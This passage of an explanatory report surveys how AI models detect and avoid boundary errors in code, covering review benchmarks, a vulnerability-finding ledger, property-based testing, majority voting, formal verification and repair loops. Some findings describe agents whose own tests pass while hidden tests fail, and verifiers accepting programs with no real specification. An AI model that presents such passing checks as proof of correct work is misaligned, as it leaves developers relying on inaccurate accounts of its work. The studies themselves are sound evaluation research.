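The 33 cases are about a quarter of the failures, which is not the same as a failure rate. On changes to comparison operators in general, the best trained models were right for 91 percent of the Java pairs and 84 percent of the C pairs. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and most of the other models were small, so the near-chance results may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

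### Long functions with many branches

Static analysers often warn about correct code, so someone has to sort the real bugs from the false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task with 433 warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of these, 139 were about possible out-of-bounds accesses, and the rest were about division by zero or missing objects. About three quarters of the warnings were false alarms.

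With a basic prompt, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 classified between 40 and 55 percent of the warnings correctly. Calling every warning a false alarm would have been correct 76 percent of the time. The models too often classified false alarms as real bugs. Claude Opus 4, for instance, recognized 83 percent of the real bugs but only 26 percent of the false alarms.

The best method combined a model with a separate analysis of which paths the program could take. It raised accuracy to 93 or 94 percent but still dismissed 12 to 25 percent of the real bugs, depending on the model.

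Du and colleagues then looked at the warnings that every method had misjudged. The functions involved averaged 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than those in the whole collection. In code with many loops and nested branches, the models often missed boundary conditions or failed to track a variable's value. For an out-of-bounds warning, the missed condition may be the check that keeps the index within range. The study doesn't count these mistakes separately, and the researchers couldn't publish the code for confidentiality reasons.

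### Reviewing proposed changes

In code review, a developer or a model reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built a code review test from real bugs in open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had models review that pull request. A model succeeded if at least one of its comments identified the known bug.

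GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini performed best when prompted to criticize and revise their own reviews, identifying about a third of the 174 bugs. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist identified 8.1 percent, even though the three models acting as judges rated 78 percent of its comments as useful on average.

Claude Opus 4.5 first removed bugs that it considered impossible to recognize from the code, which makes the benchmark easier. But the projects had accepted all of these changes, so any human reviewers had missed the bugs, which probably makes them harder to find than average.

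The benchmark has no category for boundary errors. About 83 percent of its bugs are labeled "structural", a category that covers many kinds of logic error. It does grade severity, and the two best reviewers identified 46 and 49 percent of the high-severity bugs but only 27 and 26 percent of the medium ones. An earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), also found the lowest recall for low-severity bugs. If that pattern holds for boundary errors, reviewers are more likely to miss those with mild effects, such as a wrong shipping charge on a few orders.

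Other benchmarks show that models differ in how readily they report defects. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which follows a change through several rounds of review, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 were cautious and missed many defects, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were more balanced.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found a sharper division among ten newer models. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong and 1,090 correct programs written for the same requests. Seven were lenient, including four Claude models and Kimi K3, and accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were strict and rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct programs.

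A measure called Youden's *J* allows a fair comparison between lenient and strict reviewers:

*J* = share of wrong programs rejected − share of correct programs rejected

A reviewer who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores about 0, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. None of the ten models scored above 0.15. By the same measure, the 2021 detector scored 0.70 on its artificial test but only 0.10 on the 41 real bugs. The ten models' results show that recent models can still be poor reviewers, but they concern programs built on mistaken assumptions, not boundary errors in particular, and apply only to reviewers given the information that the study provided.

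### Models reviewing their own code

A model may recognize a mistake in its own code when asked to review it. In *Broken by Default*, researchers took 89 programs with proven vulnerabilities and asked the model that had written each one to review it for security problems. The models identified 70 of them (79 percent) as vulnerable. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models know about these vulnerabilities but fail to use that knowledge when they write code.

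That interpretation is plausible, but every program in the test was vulnerable and the prompt was specifically about security, so a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100 percent. Without correct programs in the test, we cannot calculate *J* or tell whether a model recognized the vulnerabilities or tends to call any code vulnerable.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measured whether programs improved after review. Codex's programs improved when it reviewed its own drafts, but Claude's did not. The paper attributes this to Claude having already checked more of its work while writing, which left less to find in review.

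Reviews also broke some working programs. In one kind of failure, the model treated the code that handled a delicate boundary case as unnecessary and tidied it up. A check for an empty list, for example, can look redundant to a reader who doesn't see what happens without it.

A review can contain no comments because the review itself failed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which compares self-review with review by other models, 14 sessions crashed, timed out or gave unreadable output. The researchers initially recorded these as reviews with no findings. An automated system that treats a lack of comments as approval could make the same mistake. A model that reads its own faulty code to decide what the program should do can also mistake the fault for intended behaviour, as it can when writing expected results for tests.

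### Human reviewers

The studies discussed here have some evidence about human reviewers, mostly about how long they take and how often they agree. At Tencent, developers told Du and colleagues that checking one warning took about 10 minutes, and many warnings were checked twice, by different people. A model's explanation cut the time to about 3 minutes, and the researchers report that it helped even when it contained inaccuracies. They interviewed only five people, and faster checking isn't necessarily more accurate.

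Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to classify 60 review comments, partly by whether each comment identified the known bug. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 means they always agreed. The experts had the correct answer and only had to judge the comments, which is easier than finding the bug themselves would have been.

Sellik and colleagues had similar trouble collecting their real bugs. They checked by hand a list of 1,571 changes in which a programmer had altered a comparison, looking for those that corrected an off-by-one error. The work was so laborious that they stopped after confirming 41, even though they could see the code before and after each change.

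None of this shows what share of boundary errors a human reviewer would find. To compare people with models, researchers would need to give both the same mix of faulty and correct code and count false alarms as well as missed faults.

### Thousands of real vulnerabilities

The strongest evidence that models can find faults comes from security research. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects over several months. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities that this and other Claude models have found. The table shows the totals on 2 November 2026.

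| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

At least two of the published findings are off-by-one errors. One made the mail server Exim read past the end of a block of memory. Another was in NSS, a library for secure connections, which had room for 22 protocol extensions when there could be 23. The findings also include a boundary error, rated critical, that made the encryption library OpenSSL release memory too early if a certain set was empty. These projects are important and widely used, and other people had missed the errors.

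The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them and Anthropic prioritizes the more serious ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, and the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't plan to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the same outside check.

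Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed the ledger critically for the security company VulnCheck about five months after the project began. Anthropic's summary then listed 421 fixed vulnerabilities, but the detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity also cites the curl project, where five reported findings turned out to be three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one real vulnerability.

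These are good reasons to distrust the severity ratings and to treat the totals as approximate. The low number of fixes is weaker evidence against the models, because maintainers need time to check a report and write a fix. Garrity doesn't dispute that the tools are valuable for finding vulnerabilities. Even if the outside firms were wrong about a substantial share of the 6,009 findings, thousands would remain.

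Other searches of whole projects have produced far more false alarms. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-based tools with traditional static analysers. General coding agents (Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6) found the largest share of 265 known vulnerabilities. But the researchers classified 5,896 of the 6,442 warnings they examined from all the tools on active projects, or about 92 percent, as false. The study covered eight kinds of vulnerability, none of which was an out-of-bounds or off-by-one error.

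### A long search and a quick reading

A model can find thousands of vulnerabilities and still miss most of the faults in the code it reads. If a large collection of software contains 100,000 faults and a search finds 5 percent of them, the search finds 5,000 and misses 95,000. Anthropic's ledger counts discoveries, and nobody knows how many faults the models missed. A code-review benchmark, by contrast, starts with known faults and counts how many the model finds.

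A search can also read the same code many times, which helps in the same way as running more random tests. If a model has a 5 percent chance of noticing a fault on each reading, and the readings are independent, it has a 92 percent chance of finding the fault in 50 readings. Real readings aren't independent, because a model may misunderstand the same line in the same way each time. In *CR-Bench-v2*, having a model criticize and revise its review raised the share of bugs found by 7 to 13 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, depending on the judge, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.2, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. A search can vary its approach more than this, for example by starting from a different function each time, so that the fault isn't always near the end of a long text.

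Repeated reading is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues recorded costs of up to $1,248 and running times of up to 77 hours for a single project, though both figures come from older models. Repeated reading also produces more false alarms. If a model wrongly flags a correct function on 2 percent of readings, 50 independent readings will flag about 64 percent of correct functions at least once. Repeated reading is therefore useful only with a reliable way to discard false alarms.

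A model can check for many memory errors by running the program. If it suspects that a function writes past the end of an array, it can construct an input and see whether the program crashes. Anthropic's candidates include crashes as well as suspected errors, and the outside firms try to reproduce each finding they review. The ledger therefore measures reading code combined with running it, which is a more powerful method than reading alone.

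The fault in `ships_free` is harder to confirm. For an order of 50, the function returns `False` without crashing, which is wrong only because of the shop's rule. A model that suspects the comparison cannot tell whether it is wrong without knowing that rule. Success at finding vulnerabilities is therefore better evidence that models can find boundary errors like those in Exim and NSS than that they can find ones that silently return a wrong answer.

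## What reduces these errors, and by how much

A test misses a boundary error if it uses the wrong inputs or expects the wrong result, and most remedies help with only one of these problems. The figures below cover faults of many kinds, and none of the studies measures how much a remedy reduces off-by-one errors in particular.

### Property-based tests

This property-based test for `windows` checks two rules and uses Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests:

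```
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.data())
def test_windows(data):
    a = data.draw(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
    k = data.draw(st.integers(1, len(a)))
    runs = windows(a, k)
    assert len(runs) == len(a) - k + 1
    assert runs[-1][-1] == a[-1]
```

In the earlier example with the letters A to E, the faulty function leaves out DE. That breaks the first rule, which requires four runs, and the second, which requires the last run to end with E. Checking the count is more reliable. With the list 7, 7, 7, the faulty function's last run still ends with 7, so only the count is wrong.

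The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer for each list, but the rule has to be right. A model that reads `range(len(a) - k)` could copy `len(a) - k` into the test, and the faulty function would pass. Hiding the code from the model helps prevent this, for the same reason that it improves expected results in ordinary tests.

`ships_free` is harder to test this way. One natural rule, that adding to an order never removes free shipping, holds for both the correct and the faulty version. The rule `ships_free(total) == (total >= 50)` would expose the fault, but only if the generator produces 50. A hundred random orders from 0 to 999 would probably not include 50, but a hundred from 45 to 55 almost certainly would. A tester who knows to choose the narrower range could test 50 directly, and mutant feedback can lead a model to do the same.

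*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (October 2025) compared property-based tests with example-based ones. It used 16 HumanEval tasks whose reference solutions mishandle edge cases or unusual inputs, or run too slowly. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test from the task descriptions.

| Tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Property-based | 11 of 16 |
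| Example-based | 11 of 16 |
| Both together | 13 of 16 |

Property-based and example-based tests each found two faults that the other kind missed. In one task, the function should return one value if `n` is prime and another if it isn't, but the reference solution gets this wrong when `n` is zero or negative. Every property-based test restricted `n` to 1 or more, so none could trigger the fault. The example-based tests included 0, −1 and −7.

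Both kinds missed a fault in a function that returns the remainder when 2^*n* is divided by *p*. The reference solution is wrong only when *n* is 0 and *p* is 1 in the same test, where it returns 1 instead of 0.

The combined result doesn't prove that mixing the two kinds of test helped, because the study didn't try a second batch of either kind alone, which might also have found two more faults. The researchers removed incorrect tests by hand, 7 of the 146 property-based tests and 48 of the 468 example-based tests. A developer would have to do the same or deal with false alarms. People wrote the faulty solutions, so the detection rates may differ for faults in generated code.

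Property-based tests written by models have also found unknown bugs in large programs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reports 65 new bugs, confirmed by maintainers, in ten programs that include compilers and databases. The study's tool took most of its rules from documentation, which reduces the risk of copying a fault from the code. Most of the bugs it reported produced wrong results that a search for crashes would miss.

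Its inputs were less thorough than those of established fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. On the compilers and the database PostgreSQL, it reached 73 to 85 percent of a mature fuzzer's coverage. One fuzzer found 23 compiler crashes, and the property-based tests found four others. The paper suggests combining a fuzzer's inputs with rules written by a model.

### Comparing independent programs

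Running several programs written for the same task on the same inputs can reveal a fault even if nobody has written down the right answers. If one of three versions of `ships_free` uses `>` and the others use `>=`, it returns a different result for an order of 50. A developer can investigate the difference or accept the majority result. The inputs still have to include 50, because all three versions return the same results for 20 and 80.

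If all three versions use `>`, they agree on every order and the comparison finds nothing. The benefit therefore depends on how often programs share mistakes. Suppose each program has probability *p* of being wrong on a given input, and the programs fail independently. Then:

chance that at least two of three are wrong = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three programs each have a 10 percent chance of giving a wrong answer and fail independently, a majority vote reduces that chance to 2.8 percent, but it stays at 10 percent if the programs always fail together.

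*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same missile-launch program. Coding agents using 23 models wrote 69 versions in Python, Rust and Pascal, and the 48 that passed an initial screening ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

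Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 across all possible groups of three. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs. In any group with two or more of those 18, the faulty versions would form the majority on those inputs, and such groups would account for nearly all the remaining failures.

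The most common mistake, made in many versions, was to use the circle that passes through three points where the task required the smallest circle that contains them. This is a wrong method rather than a boundary error, but a shared misreading of "50 or more" would make a vote fail in the same way. The experiment also barely tested exact limits, because random decimal numbers rarely fall on them, so the 27 versions with no failures could still contain boundary errors.

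Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested boundaries more directly. They had 12 models solve 224 of the contest problems in *PROBE* and tested the programs separately on ordinary and edge-case inputs. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share this many failures on average:

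expected shared failures = *F*₁*F*₂ ÷ *T*

If two programs fail independently, and one fails 4 of 20 tests while the other fails 5, they should share one failure on average. The programs shared more failures than independence predicts, by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted values. They were therefore especially likely to fail together on the inputs where boundary errors appear. This may be partly because some inputs are hard for every model, but that would not make voting more useful.

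A vote among five programs raised reliability, measured as the chance of passing every test for a problem, from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting gave only 24 percent of the expected gain, so a developer who tries this would do better to use different models. Most of the models in the study were small or old.

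A developer updating a working program can check the new version's results against the old one's. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after a new release of Python, Node.js or SQLite changed how a function behaves, and measured how many wrong repairs would pass a pre-release check.

In one experiment, models wrote complete repaired programs. A check on typical inputs accepted 51.7 percent of gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that ran without an error. Adding one edge input, written from the release notes, cut this share to 11.4 percent. For GPT-5.6-luna, the same addition cut the share only from 71.3 to 48.1 percent. The GPT-5.6-luna result is less certain because the model wrote few wrong programs, but it suggests that a better model's remaining mistakes can be harder to catch. The release notes also showed where to look for errors, and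 no similar guide exists for a boundary error in a new program.

### Choosing tests that separate right from wrong programs

A model can write dozens of tests that all check the same easy case. To reduce this repetition, Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, trained small models to write tests that correct programs pass and faulty ones fail. For each training task, the model wrote 16 programs and 32 tests. The researchers then kept 16 tests, favoring valid ones that differed from the others in their inputs and in which programs passed them.

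They scored each of these tests by how much its results revealed about which programs were correct. If *e* is a program's result on the test (pass or fail) and *y* is the share of reference tests that the program passes, the score is:

score = Σ *P*(*e*, *y*) ln [*P*(*e*, *y*) ÷ (*P*(*e*) *P*(*y*))]

The sum covers every combination of *e* and *y*, and the probabilities are the shares of the 16 programs. A test scores zero if better programs don't tend to pass it more often.

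Suppose eight of 16 versions of `ships_free` use `>=` and the other eight use `>`, and the reference tests include an order of 50. All 16 pass a test with an order of 80, so that test scores zero. If a test expects free shipping for an order of 50, the first eight pass and the other eight fail, so it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. But if all 16 versions use `>`, they all fail that test and it also scores zero. A test for a boundary error scores above zero only if some of the model's programs avoid the error.

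One training task closely resembles `ships_free`. The program should print "bust" if three numbers add up to 22 or more, and the model wrote a test with numbers that add up to exactly 22.

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 30.2 to 35.9 percent. The researchers also used the tests to choose the best of eight programs for each task. This raised the untrained model's score by 8.8 points, to 39.0 percent, and the trained model's by 6.5 points, to 42.5 percent. Choosing among programs helped the trained model less, so its higher final score seems to come from writing better programs.

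Of the programs that passed all 16 selected tests, 86.8 percent were correct according to the reference tests. One of the incorrect programs kept two lists, `A` and `B`, and sometimes had to copy one to the other. It used `A = B`, which in Python makes both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. A test could expose this only if it made the program copy a list, change one of the two and then read the other. None of the 16 selected tests required all three steps, so the program passed them, but it failed four of the eight reference tests. This wasn't a boundary error, but a boundary error that appears only when several conditions are met at once could go undetected in the same way.

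A stronger model can write more thorough tests. Xie and colleagues had a Claude agent write 50 test inputs for each of 41 recent problems from the contest site Codeforces, to catch faulty programs that pass the published examples. The agent's tests reached a coverage of 0.952, compared with 0.809 for the best other method.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, so nobody has to think of testing the input 50. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of programming, divides a verified program into code, a formal specification and a proof. It covers Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) and Lean. Dafny and Verus complete many proof steps automatically, while in Lean more of the steps must be written out.

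Here is the faulty `windows` in Dafny, where `|a|` means the length of `a`:

```
method Windows(a: seq<int>, k: int) returns (runs: seq<seq<int>>)
  requires 1 <= k <= |a|
  ensures |runs| == |a| - k + 1
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |runs| ==> runs[j] == a[j..j+k]
{
  runs := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a| - k            // should be |a| - k + 1
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a| - k + 1
    invariant |runs| == i
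    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> runs[j] == a[j..j+k]
  {
    runs := runs + [a[i..i+k]];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which limits the permitted inputs. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, which describes the correct result. The `invariant` lines state what must be true before and after every pass through the loop. In this case, after `i` passes, the program has collected the first `i` runs. Dafny checks the loop in three steps:

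1. The invariant is true before the first pass. It is, because `i` is 0 and there are no runs yet.
2. Each pass keeps the invariant true. It does, because it adds the next run and increases `i` by one.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant guarantees the postcondition. It doesn't, because the loop can end when `i` is `|a| - k`, with one run too few.

Changing the loop condition to `i < |a| - k + 1` makes the third step succeed.

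Dafny would also accept the faulty loop if someone weakened the first postcondition to `|runs| <= |a| - k + 1`, because three runs satisfy that. A specification can also be wrong. If it says that an order ships free exactly when `total > 50`, Dafny will prove the faulty `ships_free` correct and reject the version with `>=`, because a proof shows only that the code agrees with the specification.

Models are now good at completing proofs when someone else has supplied the program and the specification. On DafnyBench, where models restore missing invariants and other hints, the best single model solved about 89 percent of the tasks, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). About 96 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models tested.

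Producing the specification, code and proof from an ordinary description is much harder. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 5.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on contest problems from VeriContest, a benchmark for verified Rust programs. The paper's own system, which gives several Claude Opus 4.7 agents separate roles, reached 7.8 percent. Newer models may do better.

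Vempaty and colleagues also showed that a verifier can accept a program without checking that its output is correct. They used an existing method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write HumanEval solutions in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of them, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny still checks such programs for problems like invalid indexes and endless loops, but it would accept the faulty `windows`. At least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed the HumanEval+ tests. The example in the method's prompt had no postcondition either, so the result probably reflects the prompt more than the model's ability.

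The researchers' own system requires a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Some of the failures may come from translating the programs into Rust or from errors in the tests, but weak specifications are another likely cause. In the paper's example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only a result of zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it.

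The system fully verified 52 percent of its attempts on the first set and 22 percent on the second. A developer who accepted only verified programs would therefore get no usable program from many attempts.

### Agents that run and repair their code

A coding agent can run a program, read the error and try again. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven older models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five attempts at each HumanEval task. Their scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points, mostly within the first two repairs. The models fixed about 77 percent of errors caused by undefined names, but only about 45 percent of wrong answers, which include most silent boundary errors. The same tests supplied both the error messages and the final scores, so the gains may be smaller on inputs the models hadn't seen.

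Repair can help only with faults that the visible tests expose. If those tests expose a share *v* of the faults and the agent correctly repairs a share *r* of the exposed ones without adding new faults, then:

share of faults left = 1 − *vr*

For example, if the tests expose half of the boundary errors and the agent repairs 45 percent of those, 77.5 percent of the boundary errors remain. Even if the agent repaired every exposed error, half would remain. If the tests use only the orders 20 and 80, they don't expose the fault in `ships_free`, so *v* is zero and more attempts don't help. Repairing a crash also isn't always an improvement, because the new program may return a wrong answer instead, as the earlier results on error messages showed.

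*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) measured the errors that remain after models have seen a set of functional and security tests. Depending on the method, 5.6 to 18.8 percent of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. In one set of 55 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no repairs because every program had already passed the visible tests, but five of those programs failed the hidden tests.

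An agent's own tests can be a much weaker check. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, develop software features in several stages. The agents could write and run tests but never saw the hidden ones. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent for all stages. An agent's passing tests were therefore very weak evidence that its code was right. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 68.6 percent.

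The researchers looked separately at 239 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed, excluding stages that followed an earlier failure. They attributed 54 percent of these failures to wrong logic or a misread requirement, and 24 percent to a missed case or incomplete work. Boundary errors could fall into either group. The tasks were much larger than `ships_free`, with a median of 426 changed lines per stage in the reference code, and a single failed test failed the whole stage.

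Hidden tests can also check for things other than boundary errors. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), 221 of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests (34 percent) failed a second set of tests, which checked requirements from code review.

### The remedies compared

The gains in this table come from different models, tasks and measures, so they don't show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | Gap it closes | Measured gain | Main cost |
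|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests alongside examples | Inputs that nobody thought to try | 13 of 16 faults detected instead of 11 | Stating a correct rule; these tests took 2.4 times as long to run as examples |
| Majority vote of three programs | No known right answer | Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131 | Writing and running three programs |
| One edge input, checked against an old version | No test of the changed behaviour | Wrong programs accepted fell from 51.7 to 11.4 percent (gpt-oss-20b) or from 71.3 to 48.1 percent (GPT-5.6-luna) | A working old version and a description of the change |
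| Choosing the best of eight programs by generated tests | No way to tell good programs from bad | Average score rose by 6.5 to 8.8 points | Eight programs per task, plus their tests |
| Formal verification | Inputs left untested | No before-and-after figure; 11.5 to 14.8 percent of verified programs still failed hidden tests | A correct specification and a proof; many attempts fail |
| Running and repairing code | Faults that visible tests expose but nobody has fixed | HumanEval scores rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points, on the same tests that gave the feedback | Up to four more attempts per task |
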